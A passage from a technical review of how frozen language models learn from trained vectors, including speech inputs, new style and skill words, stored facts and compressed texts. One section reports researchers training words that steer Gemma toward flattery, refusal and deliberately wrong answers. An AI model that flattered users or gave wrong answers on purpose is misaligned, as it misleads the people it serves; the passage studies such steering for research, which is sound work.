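A frozen model can also use inputs that are far from anything in its vocabulary. Kielian and colleagues trained one linear layer, with rescaling before and after it, to pass the output of a speech encoder called Whisper-Small to frozen language models. Gemma 2, which had learned only from text, then got 3.2 per cent of words wrong when transcribing clear recordings of people reading aloud. Gemma 3, whose training had included images, got 3.0 per cent wrong. Whisper's own decoder got 4.1 per cent wrong, but it was at a disadvantage because only the linear layer had trained on 960 hours of similar recordings.

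The speech vectors did not closely resemble token vectors. A speech vector's cosine similarity with its nearest token vector was typically 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a token vector and its own nearest neighbour. The speech vectors also lay more along directions where token vectors are weak. Kielian and colleagues ranked the directions in Gemma 2's input space by how strongly token vectors point along them. The bottom half accounted for about 27 per cent of the token vectors' total squared length, but 48 per cent of the speech vectors'.

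In a further experiment, they trained a speech layer for one language model and used a second linear map to carry its output into another. Maps fitted to word vectors or text never worked, and at least half the words were wrong in every one of their 628,167 transcriptions. Maps trained on the speech vectors did work, but usually only for the speech encoder they were trained with. One map trained on vectors from two encoders worked for both.

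These results go further than Mishra and colleagues' theorem that steered activations almost never match those a text prompt produces. They show that a vector far from any word can still carry detailed, usable information. The frozen layers must respond to directions rarely found in word vectors, because otherwise the speech would have no effect. They could read those directions without any training on speech, although the linear layer had to learn which directions they were.

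### Names, facts and operations

The recent image and speech experiments don't settle whether freezing the language model is the best choice, because none of them compared freezing and training the same model. Venhoff and colleagues report a score of 39.6 for their frozen system on GQA, a test with questions about images, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5, which also trained its language model. But LLaVA-1.5's language model has 7 billion parameters, and theirs has about 2 billion. Older direct comparisons gave mixed results. Training the body of the language model hurt performance when Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained on captions and tested on questions, but helped when Downey and colleagues trained and tested in the same language.

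These successes are strong evidence that a frozen model can learn new names for things it already knows. A new embedding table gives a frozen English model tens of thousands of foreign words, and a linear layer lets a text model name animals from photographs. This works because the old and new domains share structure. Texts in different languages describe the same facts, such as horses eating grass, and photographs of horses resemble each other in some of the ways that sentences about horses do. Images could also prompt a model to recall facts it already had, but none of these experiments tested whether the new inputs could teach a frozen model facts it lacked.

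These results are much weaker evidence for new operations. Training BERT's weights on English examples taught it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the new embeddings let it use that skill in other languages. GPT-J could already continue a description, and Gemma could already write out a sentence. Recognising a horse in pixels or a word in sound may be new to the combined system, but trained encoders outside the language model did most of the recognising.

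Grammar is harder to transfer than meaning. Artetxe and colleagues reversed their method: they trained models on ten other languages, froze them and learned English embeddings for each. They then tested whether the models chose the correct verb form in pairs such as "the authors laugh" and "the authors laughs". An ordinary English model was right 86.5 per cent of the time, while the transferred models mostly scored between 58 and 68 per cent. Guessing would score 50.

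The other models' scores don't show that they lacked the operation English agreement requires. Artetxe and colleagues also froze an English model and learned new English embeddings for it, and it scored only 58.2. The best transferred model, which had learned Russian first, scored 73.6. Each training stage used only three million sentences, which may have been too few. Even so, new embeddings failed to bring out most of the agreement ability that ordinary training gives an English model, although the frozen layers had learned from English sentences.

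## New words for styles and skills

Artetxe and colleagues gave a frozen model a whole new vocabulary. A more controlled test is to add a single word and train only its vector. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed this method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and called it neologism learning (a neologism is a newly invented word). Training continues until the model favours answers that show the intended concept over answers that don't. A soft prompt sits in front of every input, but users decide when to include a new word and in what sentence. If they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

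In one early experiment, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the length of the response is at least 600 words". A Gemma model never met the length limits when the request was in plain English, but met them much more often with the new word. Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Gemma's guesses were much more varied with the new word, even though the training data came from general questions rather than this game.

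### Seven styles in Gemma

In their later and larger study, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven styles in Gemma-3-4B. A stronger model wrote the preferred answers, following short instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", and Gemma's default answers were the rejected ones. Each word had 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions. The tests used 100 other questions.

The main measure is the percentage of the gap in scores between Gemma's default answers and the preferred answers that the new word closes. For flattery, a judge model gave the default answers 1.6 out of 10 and the preferred answers 8.5. With the new word, Gemma's answers scored 8.7, so the word closed 103 per cent of the gap (7.1/6.9).

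| Style and measure | Default | Preferred answers | With new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

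The average is 92 per cent, and long answers are the only weak case. The word itself may not be the cause, because a detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39 per cent of the same gap. The cause is more likely to be Gemma or the text generation settings.

The results depended on the training loss. The loss Hewitt and colleagues favoured raises the preferred answer's probability both relative to the rejected answer and above its original level. When they trained the words only to make the preferred answers more probable, the average fell to 70 per cent, and the word for long answers closed 4 per cent of the gap.

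They also trained words for five more specific concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. For the concept "references to islands and geographical locations", one preferred answer to a question about promotion at work compared the user to someone surrounded by water who can't reach the "promotion mainland". The five words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 that also rewards fluency and relevance, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for written descriptions of the concepts. Here Gemma itself had written the preferred answers by following those descriptions, so the words were new names for things it could already do.

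A trained word can work better than examples in the prompt. On the five styles where Hewitt and colleagues tried both with Gemma, ten examples in the prompt closed 46 per cent of the gap, while the trained words closed about 100 per cent. But the words were trained on far more examples, and ten examples in the prompt were enough for a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to close 96 per cent.

New words can also combine with each other and with old ones. When the model was prompted for two styles at once, words trained in a single sentence pattern closed 52 per cent of the gap on average. With more varied patterns and about ten times as much training, they closed 76 per cent. After "not", the words lost most of their effect, even if training had never included "not". This is weaker evidence that the model understood the phrase, because a word that did nothing after "not" would get a perfect score.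 The word for answers that Gemma itself rates highly, from the earlier paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, is a better example. Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when prompted for "extremely" this quality and 3.2 when prompted for "extremely not", which training had never covered.

### Answers that a stronger model finds more probable

All these styles have simple English descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a concept without one. The word, "likely", describes answers that get a higher average probability from Gemini than a reference answer does. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers.

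With the word "likely", 67 per cent of Gemma's answers met the criterion, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. For the two simpler concepts, examples did as well or better.

Gemma has no access to Gemini's probabilities, so the word can work only through features of the text that correlate with them. Brevity is evidently one, since the word for short answers produced likely answers even more often, 72 per cent of the time. But brevity doesn't explain the whole effect. When the prompt asked only for numbers, 10 per cent of the answers were likely and 5 per cent were short. Adding "likely" raised the share of likely answers to 24 per cent, while the share of short ones stayed at about 4 per cent. The word may have come to mean a mixture of familiar features that has no name in English, which would make it a new combination.

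### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, such as what kind of responses it stands for. They call Gemma's answers self-verbalisations. Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction and measured the effect on Gemma, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They also asked Gemma for synonyms and tested these in the same way.

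| Style | Starting word | Some synonyms Gemma gave | Gap closed by description | Gap closed by best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 39% | 24% |
| Short | accurate | exact, precise, identical | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 32% | 5% |
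| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. The synonyms did much worse, and many of them seem to come from the existing word whose vector was the starting point for training. For example, "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single" and are unrelated to saying "like". In one reply, Gemma introduced a single-sentence example as the "accurate" answer the user had requested.

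The 83 per cent also overstates how well Gemma can explain its words. Asked to describe flattering responses, it once called them almost robotic and overly formal. Other replies were themselves full of compliments, so Gemini could describe the flattery from their style. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like". Park and colleagues, who compared new words with LoRA, report that their model sometimes answered questions about a new word by inventing more words.

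A new word can change a model's answers without working as a name in other sentences. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words in two small Qwen models using only requests of the form "Give me a … answer". They tested whether the models could use the words to recognise the concepts in other texts. The words failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training loss. Words trained on questions about the concept, such as which of two texts contained more of it, passed in 17 of 18 runs, so a frozen model can learn a word as a label.

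### What a description can prove

If a description in existing words makes the frozen model behave as the new word does, then text could already produce that behaviour, and the new word named something known or a combination of known things. This holds whether Gemma or Gemini wrote the description. The inference is convincing for short answers, single sentences and flattery. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who invented the method, would probably accept it, since they concede that any concept may have a description in existing words, though perhaps a long one. They argue for new words on the grounds that they are concise and easy to combine.

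The inference requires a measure that captures the concept, and the score for wrong answers doesn't capture it. The preferred answers were factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and the judge gave these replies 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the preferred answers. The description therefore scored higher than the new word by producing a different behaviour from the one in the preferred answers.

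Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers. Its output included "lack", along with an invented etymology that traced the new word to Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The request "Give me a lack answer" still cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, one that works on models but makes no sense to people.

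Not every out-of-place word has this effect, since "record" left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences. But a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out, so people and machines may differ less than the term suggests. Training never changed the vector for "lack", so the example is further evidence that existing words, including ones nobody would think to try, could already produce short answers.

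A failed description is weak evidence that a concept is new. The training answers for "like" came from an instruction to use the word "like" as much as possible, which is easy to describe. The description still closed only 32 per cent of the gap because it was mostly about sounding solitary and awkward.

Longer soft prompts are a stronger example. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from models that other teams had improved by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or programming. They froze each model as it was before this training and trained 256 vectors to make it imitate the improved version. The vectors recovered at least 90 per cent of the improvement in 22 of 23 cases, although the researchers picked some of the reported results using the test scores.

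The vectors mainly made one mathematics model check its intermediate results more often, with words such as "But" and "Check". They closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between the two versions' next-token predictions, while written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1 per cent. The behaviour is easy to describe and probably familiar to the model, yet the description doesn't produce it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what the vectors learned can't be put into words, but a few handwritten instructions are a weak test of that, since a search might have found better ones.

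*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested a case where an equivalent text was known to exist. The researchers gave a model a written prompt telling it to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a soft prompt on those numbers alone. They then asked the model to put the soft prompt into words and used a search to improve the result. The text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Without the search, the model often gave a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant". Seven methods that searched for a text without asking the model never named the right animal.

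The wording of the question matters too. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that a soft prompt for an arithmetic task was uninterpretable on its own, but when the question kept the context from training, the model could often describe it exactly. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. The translations kept 32 per cent of the original performance on average.

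Africa and Holmes compared the activations produced by new words with those produced by ordinary text. They trained words for reckless sports advice in three frozen models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, then recorded the activations under each word and under about 1,040 typed prompts. In all three models, some typed prompt moved the activations at least as far in the word's direction as the word did. The activations under the word were more isolated than those under ordinary prompts in Qwen, but not in Gemma or OLMo. Mishra and colleagues proved that inserted vectors almost never reproduce the exact activations of a text prompt, but a new word can evidently come close.

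### Words for skills

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar use the same approach for procedures in *Skill Neologisms*. They first tested whether ordinary words already work this way. Four open models had to apply XOR to pairs of three-digit binary numbers, as in 101 011 = 110, after seeing three examples. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially, more than a written definition did. Neither the name nor a definition helped with XNOR, even though it is just XOR with every output flipped. The models had presumably learned to connect the word "XOR" with its procedure, since it appears about 15 times as often in books as "XNOR".

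For the main experiment, Berthon and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on seven operations on strings of digits: sorting them in ascending or descending order, adding or subtracting 1, reversing the string, replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0 (POL), and leaving the string unchanged. The model learned to carry out up to three in a row. For example, sorting 4165 in ascending order and then adding 1 to each digit gives 2567.

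They then froze the model and taught it two more operations. SHIFT moves each digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1. Each new "word" consisted of 20 vectors, or 17,920 trained numbers. The training examples combined the new operation with familiar ones but left one out, so the researchers could test the new word with an operation it had never been paired with.

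Accuracy was nearly perfect with the operations used in training. With the one left out, it varied:

| Operation left out of training | With INV-POL | With SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 88% | 92% |
| Subtract 1 | 86% | 87% |
| Leave unchanged | 89% | 87% |
| POL | 91% | 70% |
| Sort ascending | 73% | 52% |
| Sort descending | 80% | 46% |
| Average | 85% | 72% |

For comparison, the model scored between 75 and 100 per cent on pairs of familiar operations, depending on the length of the string. The scores for SHIFT with sorting are much weaker evidence that the model can combine operations than the scores with addition and subtraction. Shifting digits and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting alone, and the tests used both orders equally often, so a model that ignored SHIFT would score about 50 per cent.

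Training on less varied examples, in which the new words appeared only on their own, lowered the averages to 36 per cent for INV-POL and 46 per cent for SHIFT. With more than 20 vectors, the new words combined less well with unfamiliar operations, probably because the extra capacity let them fit the particular combinations in their training data.

Words trained separately also worked together. The model did much better with both SHIFT and INV-POL in its prompt than with up to 100 examples of each operation. This comparison may overstate the advantage of the new words, because a small model fine-tuned on such a narrow format may be bad at learning from examples.

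The researchers found the same in ordinary language with Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model must write a short text showing several skills at once. They chose two kinds of argument that Llama-3.2-3B handled badly, modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") and the statistical syllogism, which applies a general tendency to a particular case. They trained 20 vectors for each on 300 examples written by GPT-5. Each set of vectors improved only its own skill, but with both sets in the prompt, the model combined the two skills with high accuracy on 50 test requests graded by GPT-5. The prompts also contained a definition and an example of each skill, so the model did not have to get the meaning from the vectors alone.

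Zhang and colleagues combined much broader abilities. They trained separate soft prompts for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, using the same frozen model with 4 billion parameters. Placing all four prompts before a question raised the average score on four benchmarks from 50.4 to 67.8, while using only the matching prompt for each benchmark gave 65.4. The prompts sometimes interfered with each other. Removing the mathematics prompt raised the programming score by 1.9 points but lowered the science score by 6.5.

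### How new the new skills were

Berthon and colleagues accept that such training works only if the model's weights already contain the necessary circuits. INV-POL meets this condition. Adding 1 to a digit switches it between odd and even, so adding 1 to each digit and then applying POL gives the same result as INV-POL. For example, 472 becomes 583 and then 101. INV-POL is therefore a new name for two operations that the model had already learned to carry out in a row.

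The frozen model learned SHIFT, which is harder to explain as a combination of the seven operations it had been explicitly taught. On two digits, SHIFT is the same as reversing, but no sequence of the seven operations produces it for longer strings. Sorting discards the original order, which SHIFT needs, and POL discards the digits. The remaining operations can only reverse the string or change every digit by the same amount.

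But the model had trained on more than those seven operations. It started as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was trained on a huge amount of text, and copying an item from a nearby position is useful almost everywhere in text. Reversing a string also requires copying digits to new places. SHIFT may combine smaller steps the model already performed, or the original model may already have been able to shift digits. Testing the original model on SHIFT in plain English would help distinguish these possibilities.

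Petrov and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their models had learned only four tasks on digits, from scratch, and no prefix they trained made those models count. Qwen's pretraining, by contrast, probably supplied the parts that SHIFT needed. However, nobody has identified those parts in the weights, and the only evidence that Qwen met the condition for SHIFT is that the training worked.

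## New words for unseen entities and facts

SHIFT could draw on abilities that Qwen probably acquired from its training text. But a frozen model's weights don't contain a new fact, such as the age of the neighbours' dog, Biscuit, so a vector that teaches the model this fact has to contain that information itself.

Training can succeed to different degrees. The vector may store the fact, meaning that its numbers contain the information in some form. The model may recall the fact in the form used for training, for example by completing the sentence "Biscuit is six years old". It may also use the fact in a way it wasn't trained to, for example to work out whether Biscuit is older than a three-year-old cat. A model might be able to recall a fact without being able to use it, just as a pupil can recite a memorised sentence in a foreign language without being able to answer questions about it.

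### Vectors built from a few sentences

Lampinen and McClelland (2017) tested the basic method in *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*. They removed every sentence containing certain words from a text and trained a recurrent network (an older design, like the LSTM) to predict what remained. They then froze the network and trained only a missing word's vectors on up to ten of the removed sentences. Across 100 words, this improved predictions on other sentences with the word about as much as including the ten sentences in the original training.

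Each word in this network had an input vector and an output vector, and most of the gain came from the output vector. With a single training sentence, training the input vector alone had almost no effect. The network mainly learned when to predict the word, and much less about what the word implies for the text around it. The output vector is a reader, so only a small part of the gain came from insertion. Lampinen and McClelland suggest that the layers they froze may have to change for information about a new word to pass through the network.

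In *A La Carte Embedding*, Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) compute a new word's vector without training it. They average the vectors of the words around the new word and multiply the result by a matrix A. They fit A on words that already have vectors, so that it turns each word's average context into the word's actual vector as closely as possible. To test this, they computed vectors for 300 words from one definition each, then ranked about 259,000 known vectors by closeness to each computed one. The word's original vector had a median rank of 165.5, compared with 861 for a plain average that left out common words such as "the".

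An average is precise enough to place a word near related words, but it discards word order. "Biscuit chased the cat" and "the cat chased Biscuit" would give Biscuit the same vector, so the method can't store who chased whom.

*CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) replaced the matrix with a trained network. A frozen encoder reads example sentences with the new word blanked out. A few trained layers then turn the encoder's output into an input vector and an output vector for a frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Once trained on ordinary text, the network can produce vectors for any new word immediately.

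In one test, the model had to fill gaps in 44 sentences from a practice book for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. Invented words replaced all the answer options, and the network had seen up to four example sentences for each. With four examples, the model got 44.5 per cent right, compared with 21.8 per cent when the examples were in its prompt instead. Guessing would score 8.1 per cent, and the model scored 75 per cent with the real words. Training the new vectors directly gave a score of only 6.8 per cent, but Teehan and colleagues used just one or two training steps because they found that more made the results worse. Lampinen and McClelland, by contrast, went through their sentences 100 times.

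The model evidently knew most of the real words already, so this test is mainly about new names. The definitions it wrote for its new words show what the vectors leave out. After one sentence about a therapist applying "acupressure" to points on a patient's body, the model defined it as a substance used to heal or soothe a part of the body. Teehan and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors sometimes capture the general features of a concept but miss precise details, and a fact like Biscuit's age is a precise detail.

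### A new token for a familiar string

A single vector can give a model access to many precise details if the details are already in the weights. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, start from words that a model's tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "pal", "at" and "able" for "palatable". The vectors of the pieces contain little of the word's meaning, which the model's layers work out by combining them. Dobler and colleagues replace the pieces with one new token in three steps:

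1. Run the frozen model on up to 25 short excerpts that contain the word in its original pieces, and record the activations at the positions after it.
2. Put the new token in place of the pieces and run the model again.
3. Adjust only the new token's vector until the second set of activations is as close as possible to the first.

The target is the model's own response to the original pieces, so the method can only create a new name for what the model already associates with the word, not add a fact.

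Dobler and colleagues tested eight models on biomedical questions that contained the new tokens, and asked them to define the tokens. They also made tokens for longer strings, such as the names of famous people and sayings like "spill the beans". These are average scores in per cent, with another model judging the definitions:

| Source of the new vector | Biomedical questions | Definitions of biomedical words | Definitions of longer strings |
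|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pieces) | 66.5 | 95.8 | 90.0 |
| Average of the pieces' vectors | 60.8 | 18.6 | 6.7 |
| Training to predict the next token | 63.0 | 59.4 | 54.1 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| Token Distillation and next-token training | 64.7 | 83.3 | 66.6 |

The 74.4 average includes a zero from one model, where the new vector grew so large that the model only repeated the new token. The other seven models scored between 76 and 91.

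One vector can give access to most of what a model knows about a familiar thing, though it works less well than the original spelling. Training the vector by next-token prediction, the method most researchers use to teach new words from plain text, worked clearly worse than training it to imitate the model's activations. But imitation requires a model that already responds correctly to the old name, and no such model exists for an unknown entity.

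### Words learned from definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tried to teach a frozen model concepts from descriptions alone. They collected texts about a concept, replaced every mention of it with a new token, and trained only that token's vector to make the texts more probable. A vector trained on one text can memorise it, but they hypothesised that a vector trained on many texts has to fit them all at once, and does so best by capturing the concept. All their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

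Two of the concepts were kinds of behaviour. The first was hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, and GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs describing it. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions. Telling it not to generate the new token reduced false answers from 28.7 to 21.9 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1 to 17.6 per cent, because the model declined to answer more often. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead of the token had much the same effect (19.1 per cent false and 15.5 per cent correct).

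The other was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. The model played the teacher and responded to 306 answers based on schoolchildren's writing, 215 of which contained mistakes.

| Instruction | Recast an answer with mistakes | Corrected an answer without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 8% |
| Use the new token's technique | 62% | 54% |
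| Avoid the new token's technique | 20% | 2% |
| Use "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions in the prompt | 94% | 90% |

When given the word "recasting", the model mostly pointed out the mistakes, so the trained token conveyed the technique better than its real name did. The token also interfered less with an instruction to ask a further question, which the model followed 98 per cent of the time with the token and 63 per cent with the definitions in the prompt. But the model sometimes recast sentences without any instruction, so the token was a better name for a behaviour it already knew.

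### The Eiffel Tower and the Austral Tower

For their last experiment, Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an article about the Austral Tower, which doesn't exist. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote this second article. It runs to 35 pages and describes a steel-and-glass tower on the waterfront in Montevideo, opened on 25 August 1925. The details are consistent with one another and with Uruguayan history, but Llama can't have met them before. The researchers then tried ten prompts with each token:

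| Prompt | Eiffel Tower token | Austral Tower token |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Correct | Invented a builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it? | Correct | Correct, with invented details |
| Tell me everything about it | Accurate summary | Right general idea, but invented details such as height, construction date and architect |
| Summarise it in one line | Accurate | Right general idea, wrong height |
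| Make a joke about it | A joke about its "angle" | Almost the same joke |
| What could compete with it? | Famous landmarks | An invented tower |
| Why is it attractive? | Reasons based on fact | Reasons consistent with the article |
| Of this and another landmark, I would rather visit the one in … | Paris | New York |
| Its city is to it as New York is to … | Statue of Liberty | Statue of Liberty |
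| Its material is to it as stone is to … | A cathedral | A cathedral |

The Eiffel Tower token works as a name. Like Dobler and colleagues' tokens, it gives the model access to facts already in its weights.

The Austral Tower token conveys a large, famous tower connected with Montevideo. Of the specific facts Sastre and Rosá checked, the model got only the location right, and not reliably. In the prompt about which landmark to visit, it gave Buenos Aires, across the river in Argentina, a higher probability than Montevideo. The analogies are weak evidence that the model learned anything about this particular tower, because "Statue of Liberty" and "a cathedral" would suit almost any landmark. Sastre and Rosá conclude that such tokens mainly capture general meaning and behaviour and don't reliably store new facts.

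The test used only one invented tower and one model, and the training was short. Sastre and Rosá went through each article only three times, though with larger steps, compared with at least 200 times for the definitions of hallucination and recasting. Three passes were enough to find a name for the Eiffel Tower, so learning facts evidently takes more training than learning a name, but more passes might still work. The prompts also never asked the model to reason from a detail in the article, such as whether the Austral Tower was standing when Montevideo hosted the first World Cup final in 1930. A model that makes up the construction date couldn't answer that reliably.

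### A long text in one vector

Lack of space does not explain why the Austral Tower token failed. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a one-vector soft prompt for each text until the frozen model predicted the text almost perfectly. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for 1,568 tokens, well over a thousand words. This worked equally well for old books, which the model may have seen in training, and for fan fiction published after its release.

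The vector could also hold 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. No model could know or guess such a sequence, so the information must have come from the vector. This is strong evidence against the claim that insertion can only mix what a model already has, unless any sequence of known words counts as a mixture. By that definition, every fact that anyone can state in English would also be a mixture.

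Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how surprising a text is, not on its length. They measured surprise in bits, where a token counts as 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half and 2 bits if the probability is one quarter. One vector removed about 4,900 bits of surprise from the books, 4,800 from the fan fiction and 4,500 from the random words. A vector can hold more ordinary text than random words because the model can already predict much of the ordinary text. Capacity also grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, which is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' theorem about prompt length. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters could hold 512 tokens with one vector and 7,168 with sixteen.

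By this measure, the whole article on the Austral Tower, about 14,000 words at 400 words a page, was far too long for one vector. But the builder's name, the opening date and the height would take up perhaps 20 tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes at most about 17 bits to specify, and these facts would need no more than 340 bits.

A more likely explanation is that storing them would have done little to improve the model's predictions. Knowing that the text is about a monument in Montevideo helps the model predict nearly every passage, whereas the builder's name helps in only a few places. Names and dates are also slow to learn. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that more surprising tokens took more training steps to store, with a rank correlation of 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B (1 would mean that the two orders match exactly).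 Three passes through a long article could therefore be enough to learn the theme but not the details.

### Recall without use

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model predicted 99 per cent of its tokens when given the correct text before each one. Tarasov and colleagues show that this test is generous. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write 1,568-token texts on its own, it got only 40 per cent of the tokens right on average. The few errors the test allowed tended to be in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model wrote something else entirely. Tarasov and colleagues therefore stored each text one token at a time, adding the next token only when the model could reproduce everything so far. This gave perfect recall of 1,438 tokens on average.

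In the earlier paper *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) also trained single vectors until the model could write out a text unaided. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 texts they tried, which averaged between 23 and 237 tokens, while the much smaller GPT-2 reproduced 11 of the 20 shortest and none of the others. But when they tried to use the stored information for anything else, they could not do so without changing the model.

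Tarasov and colleagues found that such a vector can even interfere with text the model can already read. In HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.9 per cent. When the researchers stored each passage in a vector and placed it before the passage itself, the score fell to 40.8 per cent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which the model had to write its answers, storing the whole prompt in a vector reduced the score to almost zero. A random vector did little harm, so the damage came from what training had put into the stored vectors.

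To locate the problem, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the vector in some of its layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers brought the HellaSwag score back to normal but left the model unable to reproduce the text, so the same early processing that lets the model reproduce the text also disrupts its processing of ordinary text. Blocking it in most of the later layers made little difference to the score, even though those layers attended to the vector the most.

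These tests measure interference, not whether the model can answer a question whose answer is only in the vector. But together with Sastre and Rosá's failed attempts, they suggest that the vector works more like a command to recite than like a text the model has read. Training rewards recitation, because at every step the model has to produce the next word from the vector and all the preceding words. Nothing in the training requires the builder's name to be available before the model reaches the sentence that contains it. People have a mild form of this problem when they have to recite part of the alphabet to work out which letter comes before R.

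The way the vectors store text is probably another obstacle. Tarasov and colleagues stored the same text several times from the same starting vector, using different step sizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the resulting vectors reproduced the text perfectly, but they were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from the starting vector. Their changes from that vector also pointed in largely unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18.

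In a smaller model, Tarasov and colleagues also looked for a set of directions that would work for any text. They found 256 directions within which they could store an average of 742 tokens from each of 50 books, but only about 9 tokens from each of 50 other books. A fact such as a builder's name therefore seems to have no standard place in the vector. An attention head that normally retrieves a builder's name from a sentence about a building is unlikely to retrieve it from a code that differs from one vector to the next.

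A model could avoid the problem by reciting the text first, so that the facts become ordinary words it can read and reason about. Removing the vector before asking the question would probably work best, given the interference that Tarasov and colleagues measured. But then the vector serves only as a compressed copy of a prompt, and the model answers from the recited text.

Different training might produce more usable vectors. Africa and Holmes's new words worked better as labels when the training included questions about the concept. Training a vector on many questions about the Austral Tower might likewise make its details easier to use, though questions that need several facts at once would be a harder test. Neither *Concept Tokens* nor the papers on storing texts tried this kind of training. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that next-token training is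 generally unsuited to forming accurate memories, and that models need a new kind of training before they can look up arbitrary stored information.

Sastre and Rosá propose fine-tuning the model on questions whose answers are in its memory tokens. They expect a model to be able to answer such questions without reciting the whole text, but think it may have to learn how. This would unfreeze the model and train it to read the vectors.

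## How much a low-rank adapter can learn

Teaching a model to read new vectors means changing its weights, and the most popular efficient way to do that is LoRA. The correction LoRA adds to a weight matrix usually has a rank r much smaller than the matrix's dimensions, so LoRA might fail to learn some things that full fine-tuning can.

### What rank limits

A rank-r correction depends on at most r directions in its layer's input and changes the output along at most r directions. If two inputs differ only in directions orthogonal to those input directions, they receive the same correction.

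However, corrections in different layers can combine. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) start with a linear network, which only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. They prove that, under mild conditions on the frozen weights, rank-r corrections in all L layers can do as much as a single correction of rank r × L to the whole network.

For example, suppose a network has two layers that both leave their input (x, y) unchanged, and someone wants it to output (2x, 3y). This is a rank-2 change, so a rank-1 correction to one layer can't achieve it. With a rank-1 correction in each layer, the first layer can double x and the second can triple y.

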